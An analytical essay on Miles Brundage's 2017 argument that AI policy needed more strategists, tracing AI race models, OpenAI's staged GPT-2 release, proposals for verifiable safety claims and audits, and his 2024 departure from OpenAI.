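# Miles Brundage's 2017 case for AI strategists, and how it looks after OpenAI

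## The 2017 argument for more people in AI policy

Miles Brundage is a researcher in AI policy, the study and practice of how society, including companies, makes decisions about artificial intelligence. In June 2017, he argued that the field badly needed more people. He then did policy work for six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for the technology the company was trying to build, and now runs an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. His 2017 argument is worth examining because he later took one of the jobs it recommended, and because several of its claims were specific enough to check.

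At the time, Brundage had recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects, and was finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. Brundage had previously worked in energy policy in Washington, but switched because AI policy looked more neglected and could matter a great deal.

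80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published the argument in two places. One was a long article, Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. The other was the first episode of the organisation's podcast, Robert Wiblin's *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). 80,000 Hours edited the guide in later years, so the podcast transcript is the safer record of what Brundage thought in June 2017. His position in the interview was milder than the episode's title suggests. He told Wiblin he had only a slight bias towards thinking that direct work on AI needed more attention, and he advised listeners to take even that with a grain of salt, since people who work on a problem would like more help with it.

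AI strategy is the part of AI policy that deals with big-picture questions, such as how widely advanced AI should be distributed. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that could do most or all tasks that humans can. In his guide, Brundage also distinguished short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars or biased algorithms, from long-term ones that arise, or become much more acute, only once AI is far more advanced. He acknowledged that this distinction was not very solid, because "long-term" issues might arise sooner than many people expected.

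### Why the field needed people

Brundage's argument starts from the progress of technical safety research, which tries to stop AI systems from failing in dangerous ways, for instance by pursuing goals their designers never intended. The subject had been nebulous a few years earlier. Brundage credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's talks and articles with giving it legitimacy. Research agendas followed, and by 2017 postdocs, graduate students and staff at the top AI labs were working on it. Much less thought had gone into what would happen if the research succeeded and somebody knew how to build advanced AI safely, including why a developer in a hurry would bother to do so.

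Brundage told Wiblin that safety and performance might trade off against each other. A developer seeking an economic or military edge could make a system more capable by adding hardware, data or sensors before anyone understood the full range of its behaviour. Competitors might all see the danger and still continue for fear of losing the lead. Better technical research does not remove that fear. Brundage wanted an "incentive compatible mechanism", an arrangement in which developers act safely because it is also in their interest.

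In the guide, Brundage gave three reasons to start early. Solutions could take a long time to implement. Some questions are easier to settle while AI is still weak and fewer people have fixed views or interests to defend. And nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive, so a sudden advance is possible. These reasons don't depend on a forecast that AGI is near. In 2017 Brundage thought confident forecasts were very difficult and preferred to work out which futures were plausible. His view on the difficulty of forecasting later changed.

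The last step in the argument is that work on future systems is neglected. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, while a larger and faster-growing share dealt with things like driverless cars and drones. This figure is a guess, not based on a count. If most of the stakes lie with future systems and few people study them, one more person there should achieve more than one more person on drone rules. The general picture had some independent support. In its July quarterly update, FHI (2017) cited an overview of AI safety funding in which the researcher Sebastian Farquhar had found slow growth in AI strategy work, and described Brundage's guide as an attempt to widen the supply of people. Brundage also conceded that people working on short-term issues can be surer that the problem is real and that their work helps.

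### The racing model

When asked about recent progress on strategy questions, Brundage first cited *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from FHI by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The paper is about race dynamics, in which competition between companies or countries tempts each to cut safety work to avoid falling behind.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands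 for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most one point. That can decide the race when μ is small, but it makes little difference when μ is large, because skill then mostly determines who wins.

The equilibrium is easiest to follow when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team shaves its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop shaving when gain and cost balance:

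*s* = μ/(*en*), or *s* = 1 if μ is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Under public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the outcome depends only on the gap Δ between the top two teams. The leader always wins, but it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* (up to the maximum of 1), the highest it can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so a closer race is more dangerous. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

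| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a bigger role for skill both make the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, although under private information extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters enough. Surprisingly, ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that condition, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. If that is right, the race becomes more dangerous as the route becomes clearer. They suggested favouring technical approaches that offer little reward for risk-taking, building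 trust between groups, merging teams, and making agreements that take everyone out of the equilibrium.

Brundage called this a stark version of the arms race and told Wiblin that there were reasons for more optimism, because the paper covers only a certain set of assumptions. Brundage did not say which assumptions were doubtful, but the rest of the interview suggests two candidates. In the model, every unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit, and teams choose separately. Brundage expected that efficient safety measures would make coordination easier, because teams would give up little to adopt them, and that better coordination would make it bearable to adopt measures that required larger sacrifices.

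Later theoretical work gives this doubt some support. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced the assumption that the best performer always wins with a chance of winning that rises with a team's lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. In their model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, rivals who learn that they are far apart ease off, which lowers risk more than corner-cutting by rivals who learn that they are close raises it.

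Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, move further from the original. Their two firms can change speed at any moment, watch each other and pause. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a steadily rising safety threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is, so purely selfish firms can hold back if the risk is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their internal capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This finding about information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 paper's.

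People may be worse at holding back than the firms in such models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who trailed in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that choices also depended on the opponent's earlier behavior. Together, the models and the experiment make Brundage's cautious optimism look defensible, because a race to the bottom is only one of several possible outcomes. Which outcome real AI companies face depends on how much risk they perceive and what they can see of each other, neither of which can be learned from a model.

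### Access in exchange for monitoring

Brundage suggested an arrangement between AI developers in which those who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power would have to submit to safety monitoring and follow certain best practices. Anyone hoping to stay at the cutting edge would then have a selfish reason to join. Brundage told Wiblin twice that the example was not fully worked out, and he offered it only to show the kind of proposal the field lacked.

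In the racing model's terms, the scheme ties capability to safety. A team that drops its precautions still gains speed, but it loses access to hardware and ideas, so *c* falls along with *s*. The sketch leaves the hard parts unresolved. The leading developer has the least need of other people's breakthroughs, so the scheme would have to rely mainly on restricting computing power, and chip suppliers would need a reason to turn away a paying customer. Someone would also have to monitor compliance, and competitors would have to believe the results.

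By July, according to FHI, Brundage had begun a paper on verifiable and enforceable agreements in AI safety. In September Carrick Flynn, a colleague at the institute, quoted Brundage on one such arrangement, in which governments could subsidise existing developers, with money or access to hardware, if those developers opened themselves to inspection. Brundage offered this as an alternative to a big new international AI project on neutral ground, which might leak information and politicise the issue, but said that subsidies would have drawbacks too.

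### Claims that later events could check

The case for recruiting people rested on a picture of the AI world in 2017, and much of that picture is open to testing.

Brundage thought coordination was feasible partly because computing power, talent and skill were concentrated in a fairly small number of organisations. He saw "pretty much no chance" of a random outsider overtaking them by surprise. A few leading companies, nonprofits and countries might therefore agree to be careful in the later stages of development and take time to vet each other's safety procedures. (Companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems of their time are now usually called frontier AI companies.) But he also expected AI to spread and to increase what even the least capable individuals, including malicious ones, could do.

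Brundage thought those same organisations were playing a positive role and were good places to work. The one vacancy Brundage singled out for Wiblin was for a policy researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. The evidence for their positive role was that DeepMind had called for safety work early and that people at Google Brain and OpenAI had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out a research agenda. But what labs publish is weak evidence of how they act when a rival is about to overtake them, which is the situation Brundage was worried about. The guide, at least in its edited form, is more cautious and confidently recommends roles at DeepMind and OpenAI only on teams such as safety, policy and security.

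Brundage thought governments should clearly have in-house experts who understood AI and could handle a crisis or think about effects on jobs, but was much less sure that governments should lead. If states came to see AI mainly as a matter of national security, government leadership might speed up the race that policy ought to prevent. Brundage therefore hoped for a collaborative approach that went beyond the US government trying to accelerate American AI.

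Brundage also ranked research above advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected that it would be years before implementing long-term policy became especially critical. This is in tension with the guide's own reasons for urgency, because if views and interests become fixed early, others may settle the question while researchers wait for good proposals.

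Finally, Brundage predicted that more jobs in AI policy would appear. He recalled that around 2014 some graduate students were deterred from AI safety because they worried there would be no jobs, but by 2017 labs and universities were advertising AI safety positions. He thought AI policy would probably develop similarly, with jobs still competitive but somewhat easier to get as teams grew. Until then, he advised people to search widely and work in neighbouring fields. The prediction relied heavily on the analogy with AI safety, and the practical advice soon became dated. In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Brundage (2024) acknowledged that the old document was "basically obsolete".

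### Doubts at the time

Brundage admitted that the field did not yet have concrete tasks for the people he wanted to recruit. Researchers had a better idea than before of what to avoid and what a good policy would look like, but nothing "super actionable". The Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference in California earlier that year, urged the world to avoid an AI arms race. Brundage welcomed them but said it was unclear what any individual could do to stop one. He saw this as a reason to recruit, because technical safety had been at the same stage a few years before, with a vocabulary but no research agenda, and people had then written the agendas.

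Wiblin asked whether newcomers might do harm by encouraging bad regulation, drawing attention that fed an arms race, or discrediting the field through a lack of technical knowledge. Brundage took the last of these seriously but pointed out that pictures of the Terminator would circulate whatever careful people did, and that staying out had risks too. The advice was to build confidence gradually, consult experts and stay modest. That addresses the worry about reputation better than the worry about an arms race, because a careful, well-informed person can still persuade a government that AI is the key to military advantage. Brundage does warn in his guide that promoting machine intelligence as a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely.

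In 2017 Russian president Vladimir Putin told a group of students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Allan Dafoe, who directed FHI's new Center for the Governance of AI, discussed the episode in Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018). He described the remark as an off-the-cuff comment on children's science projects, which news media and national security thinkers around the world then seized on. He argued that talk of an arms race can help start one, since each side only has to believe that the other side believes in it.

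Flynn raised a different difficulty in a September 2017 post on careers in the field. Flynn had handled recruitment at FHI for more than a year and managed its AI strategy programme, and so had met the people Brundage's guide was sending. Flynn agreed that the need was enormous but thought that most of them, however talented, would struggle to contribute directly in the near term. The field was short of people with an aptitude for what Flynn called disentanglement research. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* defines this as work on ideas and questions in an area where "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined". Flynn saw Bostrom as the model of this skill, and thought that few people had it and that past success was the only good sign of it.

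Much other work had to wait for that research. Flynn asked whether there should be a national AI lab, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, and whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. He thought nobody could yet answer these questions well, and acting early on a wrong answer was risky because laws are hard to reverse. The only recommendations he considered robust were to fund safety research, commit to a common good principle and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint international research projects. The institutions also lacked capacity, and FHI alone had four operations jobs to fill. Flynn advised everyone else to build skills, get into positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, and be ready to move quickly once the direction became clear.

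Brundage commented on a draft of the post, and the two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Brundage was describing how much work there was to do, and Flynn how many people the existing organisations could use. Wiblin had already pointed out to Brundage in June that smart, interested people kept turning up and very few groups were hiring. Flynn and Brundage did differ on who could help right away. Brundage saw room for people who could summarise a literature well, or who knew about surveillance or arms control and little about AI. Flynn, too, wanted some specialists, for example in Chinese politics or international law, but thought only a rare kind of thinker could overcome the main obstacle.

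Readers of Flynn's post objected to waiting. One argued that if AI strategists held off, governments would still make AI policy, but with less thought, and the people who had shown up early would have the influence. Another doubted that clever outsiders could understand governments and companies by reasoning alone, and thought they would learn more by working inside them. Brundage had made a similar point to Wiblin when he said that jobs in Congress or at an AI lab teach people what is practical. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.

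Dafoe described a similar difficulty in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published in May 2018. He said that almost a dozen people worked at the governance centre and that interest in the subject was tremendous, but that the centre was still struggling to build a career pipeline that would match talented people to the problems they could best address. He also repeated a comparison from the Asilomar conference, where several people had put AI strategy about two years behind technical safety.

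## Brundage's policy work at OpenAI, 2018 to 2024

In the 2017 podcast Brundage mentioned a workshop on how people might misuse AI, held in Oxford that February with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later it led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report with 26 authors, among them Dafoe, Flynn and three people from OpenAI. Brundage had argued that work on distant systems was the neglected part of the field, but the report covered deliberate harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out race dynamics, which it described as urgent but beyond its scope.

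*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argues that AI can reduce the labour an attack takes. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, works better than mass spam but takes much more labour. If AI does the tailoring, an attacker no longer has to choose between reaching many people and fooling them. The report applies similar reasoning to physical attacks, for example with drones, and to political threats such as surveillance and propaganda. In Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), Brundage recalled that face-swapped "deepfake" videos spread while the group was still writing about fake video in general. He also wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw are expected to disclose it responsibly. The report raises the idea of assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, which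 Brundage soon had a chance to try.

### Three jobs in six years

Brundage joined OpenAI's policy team in 2018 as a research scientist, later became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. By AGI readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. As Senior Advisor, he told executives and the board what he thought the company still lacked. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with shaping how OpenAI released its products, and with influential publications on language models, AI agents, regulation and the governance of computing power.

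Before Brundage managed people, he usually led one project from start to finish over several months. As a manager, he spent much of his time in meetings about research and product releases, and the rest reading, writing internal memos and commenting on drafts. In his 2024 career advice, he warned that many achievements in policy work are invisible to outsiders, and that some consist of influencing one part of a much larger document. This makes the 2017 advice to work at AI labs hard to test, since nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without him. Of his work there, the release of GPT-2 left the fullest public record.

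### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns from data. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It published only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and code for generating text.

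Brundage and six others wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). They worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. They called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

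In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, with Brundage as the first-named author. The release had four steps.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released or shared alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's writing for research on detection; larger versions for selected partners only |
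| August | 774 million | Technical report on lessons so far; a model agreement for sharing systems between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text and a description of the model's known problems |

The delay gave outside researchers time to study the model. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November, OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the smaller version released in August. The small difference made the company more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and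 jihadism.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own. Suppose such a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and one text in a hundred is machine-written. Out of 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged texts.

Many academics disliked the decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, founder of the Keras software library, called it fearmongering and a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, thought it would hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the work. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and wanted academics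 to have the full model.

Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell replied that OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. On the day of the announcement, they and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage pointed out that researchers had withheld models before, but he thought OpenAI was doing something new by openly giving misuse as the reason and trying to make the practice a norm for AI labs. Clark compared it to a lawnmower company opening its press campaign by admitting that the mower leaks a little oil.

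The most useful assessment at the time came from Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding GPT-2 would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. That would stop small organisations but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, the threat that worried him most. He still valued the extra time to prepare, comparing immediate release to publishing a software flaw without warning. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

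Later events partly supported both sides. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the critics were right that copying it was feasible. But nobody had publicly released a model of that size, and two other developers had similarly held back their own large models. By November larger models were publicly available, and OpenAI released the full version, partly to complete the experiment. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the public had only had the weaker versions until then, so this does little to settle whether the caution was necessary.

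Staged release also depends on a company keeping control of the model between steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service. The model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later.

### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025, after Brundage had left, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that this view had led to its "outsized caution" over GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards.

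Brundage praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he said the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it. He said none of this rested on a belief in a sudden jump.

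The record from 2019 supports Brundage's account of the motive. The announcement focused on fake and abusive text, and on the same day he told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to a "more sort of gradual world". The record gives less support to his account of the plan, because OpenAI did not set out a sequence of larger releases until May.

Brundage cared about the history because of the rule he thought OpenAI was drawing from it. He feared that people with concerns would have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping", and called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. The blogger TheZvi objected on similar grounds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that if AI improves exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late. OpenAI did have some reason to value experience over prediction,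 because after about two years of selling access to its later models, it had found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. But that is a reason to watch how people use a system, which a staged release also allows. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, although these were among the harms that had made it hold back GPT-2.

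### Checking what companies say about safety

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) tried to address this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. "Outside experts tested this system before we sold it" could qualify, but "we care about safety" is too vague. The report discusses ten mechanisms for making and checking verifiable claims.

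| Mechanism | What it offers outsiders |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits | An independent examiner checks claims against confidential information |
| Red team exercises | Testers who think like attackers look for flaws |
| Bias and safety bounties | People who find and report flaws earn a reward |
| Sharing of incidents | Developers tell others how their systems have gone wrong |
| Audit trails | Records of development and use help investigators trace an accident |
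| Interpretability | Researchers can examine how a system reaches its outputs |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical protections back up promises about personal data |
| Secure hardware | Security features in chips support claims about privacy and security |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Companies can show how much computing a project used |
| Computing power for academics | Researchers outside industry can test claims about large systems |

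In a third-party audit, people outside the company examine non-public information. For example, a firm might say that it tested a medical AI system thoroughly for safety. It has good reasons not to publish the evidence, which may contain patients' data and trade secrets, but it can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor sees the evidence in confidence, breaks the claim into smaller ones and asks what argument and evidence support each, a method called Claims-Arguments-Evidence that safety engineers already use in other industries. The auditor can then publish a verdict without publishing the data.

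Auditing requires people to trust the auditor instead of the firm, and an auditor who wants repeat business might be lenient. Brundage and colleagues hoped that reputation would help keep auditors honest, as it does in accountancy. They also considered licences, but doubted that a single licence would suit such a varied field. Audits would also need funding, and one option was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private bodies compete to provide the detailed oversight. In 2020 there were no established techniques for auditing AI, so they recommended only a task force to study the subject. They saw private audits as a complement to government regulation.

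Brundage's 2017 sketch of access in exchange for monitoring did not explain how competitors could come to believe the results, and the report takes up that problem. A company that suspects its rivals of taking too few precautions has a reason to take fewer itself, and credible evidence that they are being careful weakens that reason. In the 2013 racing model, knowing each other's capabilities can also make teams less careful. An audit might avoid this danger, because an auditor can report on a firm's precautions without revealing how advanced its systems are.

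But verification is only half of the "incentive compatible mechanism" that Brundage was looking for. A company may know that its rivals are careful and still want to beat them, so carelessness must also have consequences, such as a fine or lost customers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that verification would not be enough on its own, and that governments and standards bodies would have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

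### Red teaming and system cards

OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice. Brundage says that his teams started its external red teaming programme, in which people from outside the company try to make a system fail or misbehave so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses. He says they also drove the creation of the first several system cards, which are documents published with an AI system that describe its risks, how the company tested it and what safeguards it added. OpenAI published a simpler "model card" with the full GPT-2, and later issued system cards for GPT-4 and its successors.

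Both practices outlasted Brundage's time there, which is some evidence that a policy researcher inside a lab can change how it works. But they give outsiders less assurance than an audit, because the company can choose the testers, decide what they see and write up their findings. The 2020 report said that a red team earns trust only if its methods are effective and the company can show that it uses them. It suggested that auditors could also assess the quality of red teaming.

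### Changes of mind

In the 2019 interview, Brundage called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI issues "super overblown" and said he was guilty of spreading it in his 80,000 Hours article. He now thought both kinds raised similar questions, such as what researchers should publish and how to avoid collective action problems. They might also involve the same people and the same policy steps, for example building links between AI labs. He blamed the distinction on overconfidence that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously.

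This correction weakens part of the 2017 case for recruiting AI strategists. Brundage had treated the small share of AI policy work devoted to highly capable future systems as a sign of neglect. If work on present systems also prepares for future ones, the true share was larger. For example, OpenAI used the release of GPT-2, a fairly weak model, to practise decisions it expected to face again.

By May 2023 AI policy had become a prominent public issue. In *Scoring Humanity’s Progress on AI Governance*, Brundage (2023) gave the world six grades for its progress.

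| Area | Grade | Brundage's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of AI's benefits and dangers | B- | The public saw significant risks and supported regulation, and policymakers had begun to take race dynamics seriously |
| Technical tools for safety and policy | C- | Too few people worked on them, and much of the investment was inefficient |
| Regulation | C+ | Serious attention was only months old and might not bring results fast enough |
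| Public input and legitimate decisions | D+ | There had been little effort so far, and authoritarian governments limited what was possible |
| Society's resilience | F | Deepfakes and voice scams were spreading, and few policymakers grasped how disruptive job losses could be |
| Steering AI towards beneficial and defensive uses | D+ | Markets produced nearly all the good uses, with no major push to change the balance |

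The grades are forecasts. Brundage roughly imagined that AGI or superintelligence would arrive within the decade, and asked how people would later judge each area if current trends continued. He graded on a curve and said he would probably never give an A. The grades are also his own impressions, with no scoring method that others could apply.

Brundage said little about AGI in the scorecard because he thought the structural problems were similar at most points. A few leading labs have far more computing power than the rest, their capabilities steadily spread to weaker labs, and people can direct a general-purpose technology towards some uses and away from others. He had described the same concentration of computing power and spread of capabilities in 2017. He did not conclude that the world could take its time, since some events might be irreversible and nobody knew how long was left.

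Brundage returned to the subject of careers in April 2024 and said his old guide was obsolete because the jobs had changed so much. OpenAI had not existed when he started out, many nonprofits were only months old, and governments had only recently created many of their AI policy posts. He therefore advised people to build general skills rather than plan for one dream job.

The shortage had also changed, or at least Brundage described it more precisely. There were too few senior researchers who could work independently and train others, and a great many junior applicants for each job. He thought this was because the field was young and experience takes time to gain. Government hiring might create junior posts, but it could also draw away the senior people who supervised everyone else. Brundage said his evidence was anecdotal, and he still wanted a bigger field. But his account had moved closer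 to Flynn's 2017 warning that existing organisations could not absorb most of the willing newcomers.

His advice about working in industry also had more caveats than in 2017. A job at an AI company still let researchers learn about the newest systems and take part in daily decisions about them. But they had less freedom to choose their topics, found it harder to publish, and could seem well informed but not neutral. Six months later, he left OpenAI, partly because of limits on publishing.

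## Leaving OpenAI in October 2024

On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday, giving up what he called essentially his dream job. He explained why in a long, friendly post of questions and answers, in which he thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on a draft.

### Three reasons

Brundage's first reason for leaving was a lack of time and freedom. He could not work on several research topics he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more effect if it came from outside the industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and its publications were reviewed from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing in industry were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he had not always agreed with the company's stance, and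 the constraints had "become too much" for him. He gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had blocked or altered, so readers cannot judge how strict the review was.

Brundage's second reason for leaving was bias. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working with its staff every day, and he was sure that some bias had affected his analysis despite his efforts. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, so even a fair argument would carry less weight coming from an OpenAI employee.

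Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He had already advised its leaders on the company's gaps, though he did not say they had closed them. The remaining work, preparing the rest of the world, seemed easier to do from outside the company. He found it hard to say which of the three reasons mattered most.

### What "not ready" meant

Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He concluded that neither OpenAI, any other frontier AI company, nor the world was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

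Brundage's verdict was about readiness in October 2024. He left open whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time. He thought that would depend on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI capabilities advanced and how hard safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

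News coverage mostly repeated Brundage's verdict on readiness, which is alarming but hard to check because he did not list the gaps in the post or say when anyone would count as ready. He disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single threshold, and his team had been working on a scale of AI levels that he hoped to publish with OpenAI.

### Urgency and advocacy

Some years earlier, Brundage had told effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many policies would be worth adopting whether advanced AI was near or far. By 2024 he still thought many policies did not depend much on the exact timeline, but he had changed his mind about forecasting because he now believed most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. As an example, he pointed to the many warnings about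 pandemics before COVID. A safety rule may be equally sensible whether the danger is three years away or fifteen, but a busy legislature is much more likely to pass it if the danger is three years away.

This gives forecasting a new purpose. A researcher choosing between policies may not need a date, but someone trying to get a policy adopted needs credible evidence that time is short. Advocates may then start to favour whichever forecast alarms people most. To guard against this, Brundage asked for measurements of what AI systems can do, extrapolations from those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve. He wanted to show urgency "truthfully and persuasively", and only so far as it was real. He accepted that action might still be slow even with very rigorous forecasts, so he wanted to study why people had treated some past threats as urgent and not others.

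Brundage's view of advocacy also changed. In 2017 he had ranked research first because there was little worth advocating. In 2024 he still thought many proposals, especially on international competition, were either bad, such as racing a rival country as fast as possible, or too vague to judge, such as a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. But he thought some measures were ready and lacked only "awareness or political will". He wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly so that the government could think more clearly about AI. He also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips, so that someone in government would know where the chips ended up. He planned to combine research with advocacy, since another research paper would do little for either budget.

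Brundage kept the big strategic questions on his list, but with less confidence than the 2017 case for strategists might suggest. One was how to weigh the benefits of spreading AI development among many organisations, which makes a harmful concentration of power less likely, against the drawback of spreading safety and security experts thinly. Giving several countries a veto over large uses of computing power might bring some of both advantages, but he thought it could be hard to put into practice. He also acknowledged that research aimed directly at an "AI grand strategy" might be vacuous, and that people might do better to build the big picture piece by piece.

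His position on race dynamics had changed little. He thought a contest between democracies and autocracies would encourage companies to cut corners and increase the likelihood of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to chip manufacturing. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China. But autocratic countries had enough hardware and algorithmic progress to build very sophisticated systems, so a Western lead would not remove the need to cooperate.

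### What an outsider can know

Brundage conceded that by leaving he would lose some information about the newest systems. But he said that public evidence was already enough to justify urgency, and that the labs' internal systems were not far ahead of what people could use. He also expected to gain credibility, because people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype. He did not know why people inside companies seemed to feel the pace of progress more strongly than outsiders did.

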